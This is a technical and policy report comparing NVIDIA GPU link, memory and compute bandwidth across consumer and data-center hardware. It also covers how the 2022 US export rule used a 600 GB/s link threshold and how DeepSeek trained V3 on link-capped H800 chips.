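In every row, the desk-side machine trails data-center hardware most in link bandwidth. However, the RTX 5090 trails almost as far in computing speed, and the DGX Spark almost as far in memory bandwidth. The two classes differ least in memory capacity, and the Mac Studio has nearly twice as much memory as a GB300 chip.

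Whole systems differ more. The GB300 rack has 72 times the computing speed of a DGX Station, 79 times the GPU memory and 81 times the memory bandwidth. Its total NVLink bandwidth of 130 TB/s is 650 times that of the station's network ports. The gap in link bandwidth is about nine times the gap in computing speed because each chip in the rack has nine times the station's link bandwidth.

An older server with eight H100s is a closer match. It has 3.2 times the station's computing speed, 2.5 times its GPU memory and 3.8 times its memory bandwidth, but 36 times its link bandwidth. The last ratio exaggerates the station's disadvantage, because link speed hardly matters for a job that fits on the station's one large chip. Eight H100s need fast links because they have to divide a model among themselves, and much of the data that crosses NVLink in the server would stay inside the station's chip.

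Both earlier formulas imply that a slower chip needs less link bandwidth. For every trillion operations per second, a GB300 chip in a rack has 0.72 GB/s of link bandwidth, an H100 has 0.91, and an RTX 5090 has 0.61. On paper, a few RTX 5090 gaming cards in one computer would lose only a slightly larger share of their time to communication than the same number of GB300 chips in a rack.

Gaming cards run into trouble when a job needs more than a few of them. Matching the computing speed of one GB300 rack would take about 860 RTX 5090s, which would draw nearly 500 kilowatts at NVIDIA's rating of 575 watts each. Only a few would fit in one computer, and the rest would have to communicate over a network. In the rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at the full NVLink rate. The number of chips that a fast link can connect therefore separates gaming cards from data-center hardware more clearly than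 the link's speed does.

### A data-center chip at a desk

The DGX Station is the hardest machine to classify by chip, because it contains one Blackwell Ultra GPU, the same type used in the GB300 rack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches DGX Station with its bleeding-edge GB300 Grace Blackwell Superchip* (2026), Dell, HP and four other companies sell the station. It draws up to 1,600 watts. NVIDIA's total for the rack works out to 15 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit compute per GPU, the same as the station's figure. The station's GPU has about 10% less memory and about 11% less memory bandwidth than each GPU in the rack.

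About two thirds of its 748 GB of memory is CPU memory, with a bandwidth of only 396 GB/s, less than half that of a gaming graphics card from 2020.

The 900 GB/s in the specification is the bandwidth of NVLink-C2C, which connects the GPU to the machine's own CPU. The specification lists no NVLink connection to other GPUs. Buyers can add a workstation card such as the RTX PRO 6000, but it would communicate over PCIe.

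The station's network adapter connects it to other machines at up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s in each direction, according to NVIDIA's *System Overview*. The datasheet mistakenly gives this figure as "up to 800 GB/s", though it also lists the adapter's two ports at 400 gigabits per second each. NVIDIA describes linking at most two stations, which requires two 400-gigabit cables according to *Connect Two Stations*.

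The GB300 rack also has an 800 Gb/s network adapter for each GPU, in addition to NVLink. The two machines therefore have nearly the same chip and the same network speed, and differ mainly in the scale-up link. This makes the station a better test than any gaming card of what NVLink contributes.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, suppose that a switch connected eight stations, which is more than NVIDIA describes, and that each sustained the 1,048 trillion operations per second measured on GB200 chips. With tensor parallelism, each chip would compute for 0.050 ms per token and then take 0.092 ms to send its 9.18 MB over the network, compared with 0.010 ms in the rack. If computing and sending did not overlap, training would take about 2.4 times as long on the stations as in the rack.

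Pipeline parallelism would remove most of that penalty, because the 33 KB it requires per token would cross the station's network in less than a microsecond. The pipeline's idle time would be the same in a rack.

For the pair of stations that NVIDIA does describe, computing speed limits training much more than the links do. At the same sustained speed, two chips would need about 95 years to do the arithmetic for training this model on 15 trillion tokens, and a full rack would need more than two and a half years. Developers who want the model within months have to combine many racks, which exchange data through the same 800 Gb/s adapters that the station has.

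Judging by the specifications, a warehouse full of desk-side stations would be a poor but usable training cluster. Its chips would have the usual scale-out network but no scale-up domain. This would hurt mixture-of-experts models most, because their expert traffic benefits from NVLink. The specifications don't show whether such a cluster would run reliably, and buying thousands of complete workstations would be an unusual way to build one.

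Desk-side machines can have scale-up links. In 2020 NVIDIA sold a DGX Station with four A100s joined by NVLink. It ran from an ordinary power supply, and its NVLink domain was half the size of a server's. The 2026 model has twice the computing speed of the four A100s together and about four fifths of their memory, all on one chip, so it needs no link to do the work that once took four chips.

Power would limit a newer version. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a B300, the server version of the Blackwell Ultra, uses 1,100 watts. Two would draw more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply. A desk-side scale-up domain would therefore need smaller chips or special wiring, and NVIDIA doesn't put NVLink on its smaller current cards.

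### How gaming cards lost NVLink

NVIDIA removed NVLink from its consumer cards in stages. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Founders Edition Review*, even the RTX 2070 Super, well below the top of its generation, had it. In the next generation, released in 2020, the RTX 3090 was the only gaming card that kept it. Neither the RTX 4090, released in 2022, nor the RTX 5090 has it.

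NVIDIA lists the RTX 3090 with four NVLink links that total 112.5 GB/s across both directions, less than a fifth of the A100's 600 GB/s. A bridge joined two cards, and NVIDIA did not support groups of three or four. The bridge still had nearly twice the bandwidth of the card's PCIe connection.

Comparing each gaming card with a data-center chip of about the same time shows what changed:

| Data-center chip and gaming card | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link |
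|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and RTX 3090 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| H100 and RTX 4090 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 14 |
| GB300 and RTX 5090 | 12 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 14 |

In the first pair, the link gap was only slightly larger than the gap in computing speed. It then nearly tripled, partly because the H100 had faster NVLink and partly because the RTX 4090 had only PCIe 4.0, at 64 GB/s. Since then the other gaps have grown while the link gap has stayed the same. Link speed was therefore a better way to tell gaming cards from data-center chips in 2022 than it is now. (The GB300 owes some of its lead to packaging, since NVIDIA now builds each of these GPUs from two pieces of silicon.)

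Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told reporters in September 2022 that the removal freed the chip's input and output area, which the company needed for other things and used to "cram in as much AI processing as we could", according to TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022). He said the new cards could exchange data over PCIe 5.0, which was fast enough to make the removal a better trade-off.

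The second part was wrong. When TechPowerUp asked for confirmation, NVIDIA replied that the new generation did not support PCIe 5.0 and that PCIe 4.0 had plenty of bandwidth for graphics. This may well be true of games, but it is not evidence that PCIe 4.0 is fast enough for AI training. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, computing speed more than doubled, while the bandwidth of the fastest connection between two cards fell by over 40%. NVIDIA's gaming cards did not support PCIe 5.0 until the RTX 5090.

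The claim about chip area is more plausible. Links need circuits at the edge of a chip, where connections to memory and the rest of the computer also need space. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* reports NVIDIA's position that the RTX 4090's processor does not support NVLink because the company used the transistors and space for other functions. Gigabyte's circuit board still had a place for the connector, but without copper contacts. That place may be left over from the previous design, and it is not evidence that the chip has a working link. NVIDIA has not published how much area the link would have taken, so nobody outside the company can tell how much computing speed it gained by leaving the link out.

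Demand for NVLink among gamers had also fallen. They once used it for SLI, NVIDIA's system for drawing one game with two cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce Ampere Architecture, Board Design, Gaming Tech & Software* called multi-GPU gaming a dying technology and said NVIDIA had restricted SLI to more expensive cards with each generation. Putting a link on every card for the few buyers who wanted it for AI or rendering would have been hard to justify on gaming sales alone.

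NVIDIA's decision in 2020 not to offer links on the RTX 3080 was ordinary product segmentation, which means selling one design at several prices by withholding features from the cheaper versions. Cost cannot explain the decision, because the RTX 3080 used the same processor design as the more expensive RTX 3090, so the link circuits were already part of the chip. NVIDIA did offer links on the RTX A6000, a professional card with that processor, and advertised the combined 96 GB of two linked cards.

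Drivers create another difference. NVIDIA's standard driver for the RTX 4090 does not let cards read each other's memory directly over PCIe, although Huang had described such transfers as the replacement for NVLink. Data has to pass through the computer's main memory instead. In 2024 the company tiny corp published a modified driver that enabled direct transfers on these cards, which showed that the hardware could support them. With the standard driver, training should be slower than an estimate based on the card's PCIe rate.

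License terms do not change the hardware. Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to its GeForce driver license that prohibits use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The clause can keep a large cloud company from filling its data centers with gaming cards, but it does little to stop buyers who are willing to ignore the license or against whom NVIDIA cannot enforce it.

These distinctions affect how permanent the gap is. NVIDIA could change a driver or a license in a day, but it would have to design a new chip to restore NVLink to gaming cards. A rack-sized scale-up domain also needs a lot of expensive equipment outside the GPUs, whatever NVIDIA's product policy. By Lockwood's count, the GB200 NVL72 has 18 NVLink switch chips, and each of its 72 GPUs connects to every one, for a total of 1,296 connections.

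### How fast links have grown

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. By their estimate, 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. When they looked only at the fastest GPU of each year, computing speed doubled every 1.32 years and both memory measures doubled about every 2.7 years.

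They did not estimate a growth rate for links, but successive generations of NVLink give a rough one. The V100 of 2017 had 300 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, according to Zhang, in *A100 white paper*. Bandwidth rose to 600 GB/s with the A100 in 2020, 900 with the H100 in 2022, 1,800 with Blackwell in 2024 and 3,600 with Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA launched in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote live blog* (2026). This twelvefold increase in nine years means bandwidth doubled about every 2.5 years. Through Blackwell alone, the doubling time is 2.7 years.

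On top data-center chips, link bandwidth has therefore grown about as fast as memory and much more slowly than computing speed. This calculation uses five data points and covers a shorter period than Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, but links also fell behind computing speed in Hazy Research's comparison of the A100 with the B200.

NVIDIA has made up for some of this by joining more chips. The total NVLink bandwidth of a scale-up domain rose from 2.4 TB/s with eight V100s to 260 TB/s in a Vera Rubin rack, a 108-fold increase. Faster links account for a factor of twelve and the additional chips for a factor of nine. The additional chips also add computing speed, so they do not improve the ratio of bandwidth to compute, but they let engineers keep more of a model's traffic off the slower network.

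Memory has also improved faster on data-center chips. Among the GPUs in the study, capacity and bandwidth grew about 14 percentage points a year faster on chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than on those with graphics memory, the cheaper type that gaming cards use.

Links between gaming GPUs have barely improved since 2020. The RTX 5090's PCIe 5.0 connection has only 14% more bandwidth than the NVLink bridge between two RTX 3090s, while the cards' computing speed has almost tripled.

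## Why did the 2022 export rule test a chip's links as well as its speed?

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS keeps a list of goods that may need an export license, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 2022 rule added ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips.

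From October 21, shipping such a chip to China required a license, and BIS said it would presume against granting most applications. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen's analysis that month for CSIS, a Washington research center, called the license requirement a ban in practice. The rule also covered many chips made outside the United States with certain US technology or software.

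### Fast and well connected

ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its connections to other chips, leaving out volatile memory, could carry at least 600 GB/s in total across both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to at least 4,800.

Volatile memory loses its contents without power. The HBM beside an AI chip is one example.

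Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips on one scale even when their makers quote speeds for different kinds of numbers. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip supported several bit lengths, the highest product counted. Exporters had to use the highest figures in the maker's manuals or brochures, but without the sparsity shortcut. For analog circuits, which have no bit length in the ordinary sense, the rule multiplied the speed by eight.

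The A100 runs at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives a speed score of 4,992, only 4% above the threshold. Its NVLink bandwidth is exactly 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090, a gaming card released the same month as the rule, has a higher speed score of about 5,280, based on NVIDIA's top 16-bit figure of about 330 trillion operations per second. But it connects only through PCIe, at 64 GB/s.

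| Chip | Speed score (threshold 4,800) | Fastest link, GB/s (threshold 600) | Covered by 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,280 | 64 | No |
| RTX 3090 | About 2,300 | 112.5 | No |

The RTX 4090's score overstates its speed, because with 32-bit running totals the card is only about half as fast as the A100. The rule did not account for this difference, so only the link condition kept the RTX 4090 off the restricted list.

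The speed condition also excluded products such as network switch chips, which do little arithmetic but would have met the link condition because they can move far more than 600 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later confirmed, in reply to a public comment, that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both the speed and link thresholds, a chip could be ten times as fast as an A100 and still fall outside ECCN 3A090 if its link bandwidth was just under 600 GB/s.

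### What counted as a link

The link condition could separate the RTX 4090 from the A100 only because it left out memory traffic. The RTX 4090 exchanges about 1,000 GB/s with its own memory and the A100 about 2,000, so both would have exceeded 600 GB/s if that traffic had counted.

However, the rule counted connections to chips of any kind, including the CPU. Read literally, it added the A100's PCIe connection to its NVLink, totaling 664 GB/s. This made no difference to the A100, but it would matter for some newer machines. The GPU in the 2026 DGX Station would have met the 2022 condition through NVLink-C2C alone, although that link connects it only to the machine's own CPU. The test measured how fast data could leave a chip, which is only a rough guide to how well the chip works in a group.

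Companies found the measure hard to apply. One commenter asked BIS for a definition that explained how to add up the transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs.

The condition also applied to chips that "are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate. A maker therefore could not stay below the threshold by using a software setting that the buyer could undo.

A companion entry, ECCN 4A090, extended the restriction to any computer that contained even one chip above the limits. The 2020 DGX Station, a desk-side machine with four A100s, therefore needed a license for China, while a data-center server full of RTX 4090s did not need one under these entries. One commenter objected that a single restricted chip could bring a whole civilian product under control. BIS kept the provision because buyers could otherwise have obtained restricted chips by ordering computers that contained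 them.

### A lower entry that used "or"

The 2022 rule also added ECCN 3A991.p, an entry with much lower thresholds. It covered chips with either a speed of at least 8 TOPS, regardless of bit length, or links of at least 150 GB/s. All four chips in the table far exceed 8 TOPS, so the RTX 4090 fell under this entry despite its slow link.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this entry required licenses on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea. The two entries suit different aims. A government that wants to keep nearly all modern computing hardware out of a country has no reason to exempt gaming cards, so joining the conditions with "or" works well. In China, BIS wanted ordinary trade to continue, and the second condition reduced the number of products that needed a license.

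### The supercomputer definition

The rule contained a separate control on supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaFLOPS in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 petaFLOPS in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet or less. BIS illustrated the volume with racks that measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet each. At that size, the limit corresponds to 400 racks on 6,400 square feet of floor. Adjacent floors and empty space between racks can count toward the volume.

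This definition has no bandwidth threshold. A note describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of closely coupled computing cores, and a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in 2023 that a supercomputer's cores typically work in one location and communicate over a high-speed interconnect "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". Computers that communicate over the internet across long distances do not qualify. BIS added that the note was a general description and imposed no requirement beyond capacity and volume.

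Both are scale-out networks, so BIS counted much slower links as "high-speed" for a whole machine than for a single chip. The limit on volume partly serves as a link test, since the owner of 400 racks in one building is unlikely to leave them unconnected.

Enough gaming cards together could meet this definition. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at about 83 trillion single-precision operations per second, so about 2,400 of them, or only six in each of 400 racks, would reach 200 petaFLOPS. In China, such a system would have counted as a supercomputer, even though ECCN 3A090 covered none of its chips.

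Under the supercomputer control, an exporter needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that an item would go into a supercomputer. That knowledge is harder to establish than a chip's specifications. One commenter noted that an operator could buy a smaller system and quietly upgrade it past the threshold with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that exporters should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China. Kendler, the Commerce Department official who presented the rule, advised exporters to ask BIS for guidance if they could find a machine's computing capacity but not its floor space.

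By contrast, an exporter could apply the chip test with a datasheet and a calculator. BIS expected about 1,600 additional license applications a year from its new entries for chips and computers, and only five from the supercomputer control.

### Older rules that counted links

US export rules already took connections between processors into account in the 1990s. They rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, a formula that discounted the speed of combined processors according to how they were connected. A simpler formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, later replaced it. As BIS explained in 2023, that formula measures the combined performance of several chips, whereas ECCN 3A090 tests one chip at a time.

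Some older entries that mention links directly were still in force in 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted them in the new rule:

- ECCN 3A991.a.3 covers microprocessors with more than one bus or port that connects them directly to parallel microprocessors at 2.5 MB/s.
- ECCN 4A994.c covers electronic assemblies that can combine 16 or more processors.
- ECCN 4A994.j covers equipment specially designed to connect separate computers at more than 80 MB/s. It leaves out internal buses and ordinary network controllers.

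The 600 GB/s threshold of 2022 is 7,500 times the 80 MB/s in 4A994.j and 240,000 times the 2.5 MB/s in 3A991.a.3. Any fixed link threshold eventually covers ordinary hardware and no longer helps to separate large systems from small ones. If NVLink bandwidth keeps doubling about every two and a half years, 600 GB/s will become just as outdated.

The older entries also used links differently. In 3A991.a, either a fast connection or a high clock rate is enough to bring a microprocessor under control. ECCN 3A090 used links to narrow the control, so a fast chip without fast links was not covered.

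Buyers can get around a formula for whole computers by importing parts and assembling the cluster themselves. Testing each chip avoids this problem, but a customs officer can't tell from one chip what cluster it will join. The chip's link bandwidth at least indicates what kind of system the maker designed it for. This may be why the rule tested each chip's links, but BIS never made this argument in public.

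### What officials gave as their reasons

The introduction to the 2022 rule explains why the government wanted to restrict advanced chips, but it does not mention transfer rates or explain the figure of 600 GB/s. BIS wrote that China was rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations per second, and intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. It cited surveillance as well as military uses such as planning, radar, signals intelligence and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also asked the public whether a broader or different control on these chips would be better.

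Kendler came closest to giving a reason in the October briefing. Kendler said BIS had drawn the measures narrowly so that they would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". The restrictions on chips and supercomputers were meant to apply only to the most advanced ones in existence. Asked which definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler said the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

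The briefing was loose about at least one number. Kendler equated the supercomputer threshold of 100 petaFLOPS with exascale, which normally means 1,000 petaFLOPS.

A narrow technical scope mattered more in 2022 than before because the new rule applied to every buyer in China. Earlier restrictions had singled out particular buyers. According to CSIS, the US government stopped Intel in 2015 from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but the centers obtained them through shell companies and kept building leading machines. A rule that covers all buyers avoids this problem, but it treats a weapons laboratory and a video game company alike, so its technical conditions have to exclude ordinary trade.

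BIS could have kept the rule narrow with a second condition on memory instead of links. The A100 has 3.3 times the memory capacity of the RTX 4090 and about twice the memory bandwidth, but more than nine times the link bandwidth. Links gave the widest gap of the three, and a threshold set in a wide gap is less likely to catch a product by accident. BIS may have chosen links for this reason, for their role in training large models, or for both.

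### What analysts inferred

According to Allen's CSIS analysis, the White House used the link condition to limit the control to chips designed to be networked in the data centers and supercomputing facilities that train and run large AI models. China could still buy powerful parallel processors built for individual computers, such as those in game consoles. This explanation fits the rule's wording and the products available at the time, but Allen cited no official for it, so it is best read as a well-informed inference.

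The thresholds suggest that officials started from a list of products. Several weeks before the rule, the Commerce Department sent letters to NVIDIA and AMD restricting sales of their top AI chips to China. When a questioner at Kendler's briefing noted that the companies had publicly named the affected products, including the A100 and H100, Kendler declined to comment on individual letters. The published thresholds fell exactly at the A100's NVLink bandwidth and just below its speed score, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

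The 600 GB/s threshold makes more sense as a line between existing products than as a point where training becomes impractical. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, each chip computes for 0.131 ms per token. A 600 GB/s link, at 300 GB/s each way, adds 0.031 ms if computing and sending do not overlap. Halving the link rate raises that to 0.061 ms, so training takes about 19% longer. A chip slightly below the threshold would therefore be almost as useful as one slightly above it.

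Government sources told Allen (2025), as he reports in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that officials knew the rule would block the A100 and the upcoming H100. The officials concluded that Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a 2017 chip. They also assumed that NVIDIA would need the usual several years to design a new chip for China that exceeded one threshold but not the other.

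This account comes from unnamed sources more than two years later, and it concerns the rule's expected effects, not the reason for testing links. It still helps explain why officials were not more worried that the rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds. They also seem to have disregarded gaming cards, since the RTX 4090 was five years newer than the V100 and remained legal to sell. Their forecast depended on how long a new design would take, but NVIDIA did not need a new design. It slowed the links of finished A100s and sold them in China as the A800.

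## What happened when Nvidia sold chips with slower links?

A month after BIS published the rule, Chinese distributors were advertising a new NVIDIA chip called the A800. The Lenovo Press product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists NVLink speed as the only difference from the A100, at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Computing speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth were the same. Lenovo offered the A800 in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, where it did not offer the A100.

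Comparing A800s with A100s is close to a natural experiment. If a model trains more slowly on A800s in otherwise identical servers, the slower links must be the cause.

NVIDIA said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022 and "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, Clarke reports in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The programming restriction mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to go faster. NVIDIA cut the bandwidth further than the rule required. The A800 had the bandwidth of only eight of the A100's 12 NVLink links, but ten links plus the PCIe connection would have come to 564 GB/s, still below the 600 GB/s threshold.

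The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, followed in March 2023. NVIDIA declined to say how the two differed, but a chip industry source told Reuters that the H800 had about half the H100's transfer rate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China's export ban* (2023). Zhao and colleagues, who used H800s at DeepSeek, later gave the rates as 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100.

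NVIDIA also reduced the H800's double-precision (64-bit) speed. NVIDIA (2023) lists the PCIe card version of the H100 at 26 trillion double-precision operations per second, whereas the H800 card has 0.8 trillion. Neural networks mostly train at 16 bits or fewer, so this cut hardly affects AI. The chip test did not require the cut, since slower links were enough to pass. NVIDIA probably made it because of the separate control on supercomputers, which starts at 100 petaFLOPS of double precision. Fewer than 4,000 H100 cards would reach that figure, compared with 125,000 H800 cards.

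Sales of both chips to China ended in October 2023, when the US government revised the rule, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*.

### Forecasts of the slowdown

Analysts disagreed about how much the slower links would matter. Caixin's *Will Nvidia's Custom-Made New Chip for China Work?* (2022) reported that industry analysts expected the A800 to be fast enough for most applications. Euronews (2022) reported that Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. But NVLink connected only the chips inside a server, and Nvidia had not slowed the networks that connect thousands of chips.

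For the H800, Taipei Times (2023) carried several estimates:

- Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped companies train models on limited hardware, expected systems to run 10–30% slower. Rao thought better algorithms could get around the limit and did not expect it to become a barrier for about ten years.
- An unnamed industry source considered a chip that took twice as long. Training would then cost $20 million instead of $10 million, which the source called unpleasant but no obstacle for Alibaba or Baidu.
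- Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. This describes an upgrade within Tencent, so it doesn't tell how H100s would have compared.
- Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, said AI companies seemed to regard the handicap as small and manageable.

None of these people reported training the same model on both versions of a chip, but the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips gives a rough check. The H800's 400 GB/s is 200 GB/s in each direction. With tensor parallelism, each chip computes for 0.131 ms per token, then sends data for 0.046 ms on an H800 or 0.020 ms on an H100. If the chips never compute and send at the same time, training takes 17% longer on H800s. DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB/s of the rated 200. If H100s also reach 80% of their rated speed, the difference is 20%, near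 the middle of Rao's range.

The slower links are unlikely to have doubled training time. They were the only difference between the H800 and the H100 that mattered for AI, so training on H800s could take at most 2.25 times as long (900 divided by 400), and only if the chips did nothing but communicate. For training to take twice as long, the H800s would have to spend nine times as long communicating as computing. No competent team would train a large model that way, and the unnamed source may have chosen the number only to make a point about money.

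NVIDIA said the rule forced it to make products "with an expanding gap" between China and other markets. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, expected the gap to grow quickly because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in reassuring Washington, but the arithmetic supports its prediction. The table applies the same example to three generations of chips, all limited to 400 GB/s. In the table, the A800 and H800 run at 40% of their theoretical peak. The last row is for a hypothetical GB200 with its NVLink cut to that limit, running at the speed measured on real GB200 systems.

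| Chip limited to 400 GB/s | Unrestricted version | Extra training time in the example | Most extra time possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100, 600 GB/s | 3% | 50% |
| H800 | H100, 900 GB/s | 17% | 125% |
| Hypothetical GB200 chip | GB200, 1,800 GB/s | 59% | 350% |

A fixed cap on link speed, like an old PCIe bus, holds back faster chips more. The A800's buyers lost almost no performance, and the US government stopped sales of the capped chips before Nvidia reached a generation that the cap would have slowed severely.

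### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours, nearly all of them in a main run of less than two months. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had stockpiled H800s before the ban, according to the South China Morning Post.

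Each server held eight H800s, and each GPU had its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card. Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but NVIDIA's H100 servers have the same arrangement. In each direction, NVLink ran at 200 GB/s and InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, a ratio of four to one, compared with nine to one in an H100 server.

DeepSeek's clearest response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism when training V3. The model has 61 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers, so splitting every layer across eight chips would make each chip send about 6.1 MB per token. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, each chip's share of the computing takes 0.072 ms per token. Sending the data would take 0.031 ms over the H800's links and 0.014 ms over the H100's. If sending did not overlap with computing, tensor parallelism would add 42% to the computing time on H800s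 and 19% on H100s.

Tensor parallelism also saves memory by dividing each layer among several chips. To do without it, DeepSeek recomputed some intermediate results during the backward pass and kept a running average of the parameters in CPU memory.

DeepSeek instead divided V3's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages. Passing one token between stages takes only about 14 KB in each direction, a light load even for InfiniBand.

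Most of the traffic came from expert parallelism. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 specialist sub-networks, which DeepSeek spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of these specialists and to one shared by all tokens. If the eight specialists were in eight different servers, InfiniBand would have to carry eight copies of the token.

DeepSeek therefore limited each token to at most four servers. InfiniBand delivers one copy to each server, and NVLink forwards it to the right GPUs inside. This at least halves the InfiniBand traffic in the worst case. The limit also changes the model, because a token sometimes cannot use a specialist it would otherwise have used.

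DeepSeek limited routing because of InfiniBand, not because of the cut in NVLink. At 160 GB/s, NVLink can forward about 3.2 copies of a token in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one. A token that uses eight specialists in four servers requires only two copies per server on average. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each token could have used up to 13 specialists without increasing communication time. NVLink had spare capacity, so restoring it to 900 GB/s would have done little to speed up this traffic.

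Even with the routing limit, communication between servers took about as long as computing. Doing one after the other would have nearly doubled training time, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe to overlap the two. It feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the expert traffic then ran during computation. The schedule required each chip to store two sets of parameters, because it served as an early stage for one direction and a late stage for the other.

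DeepSeek also sent tokens to the specialists as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic. It kept the returning results at 16 bits because they needed more precision.

### Did engineering cancel out the cap?

On one reading, the cap failed because engineers avoided most of the slowdown it would have caused. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's training ran at 432 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 385 trillion under a stricter way of counting. These figures are 44% and 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak, about the same as the 40% assumed for an H100 in the earlier example. The percentages somewhat overstate how fully the H800 was used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Still, the chips clearly did not spend most of their time waiting for data.

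The other reading is that the cap handicapped DeepSeek in ways that V3's success makes easy to overlook. DeepSeek used up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication instead of computing. Gaps in the pipeline left chips idle for about two seconds of every 20-second training step. Designing the schedule and writing the communication software also took skilled engineers' time, which the GPU-hours do not include.

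Faster NVLink would have removed only part of this overhead. Much of the communication work was moving data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which H100 servers also have to do, and pipelines have gaps on H100s too. If the run took 20% longer than it would have on H100s, as in the tensor-parallel estimate, the extra time was about 460,000 GPU-hours, or $0.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. The actual loss was probably smaller, because DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which the slower links would have hurt most.

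The first reading is therefore closer to the truth about the link cap, but this doesn't mean that export controls on chips in general are futile. The H800 had the H100's full 16-bit computing speed and memory, and its speed score was more than three times the 2022 threshold. V3 shows that a skilled team can train a leading model on very fast chips with moderately slower links, but it is no evidence that the same team could have done so with slow chips.

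DeepSeek's engineers were also better than most at working around the slower links. Other buyers of the H800 may have lost more performance, at least until DeepSeek published its communication software for anyone to use.

Having too few chips probably held DeepSeek back more than the slower links did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. At best, eight times as many chips would have finished the main run in about a week, while restoring the links' full speed would have saved only days.

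Zhao and colleagues do not specify the constraints. They could mean the 2023 ban on sales or the supercomputer control. If the H800 matches the H100's ordinary single-precision (32-bit) speed of 67 trillion operations per second, 2,048 of them come to 137 petaFLOPS, below the control's limit of 200. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, still thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably broke the rule. In its calculations for the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, IFP counts a faster format called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely. By that measure, about 400 H800s would reach the limit.

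IFP favors stricter controls and attributes DeepSeek's success partly to slow rulemaking. It calls the H800 "a slightly modified version" of the H100 and notes that NVIDIA could sell it for nearly seven months. It argues that Chinese firms would have developed powerful models much more quickly with full access to leading American chips, and cites a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive that chip bans, not money, were the company's problem. This is a plausible argument for limiting how many good chips a country can buy, but it gives little support to a rule that allows the chips to be sold with slower links.

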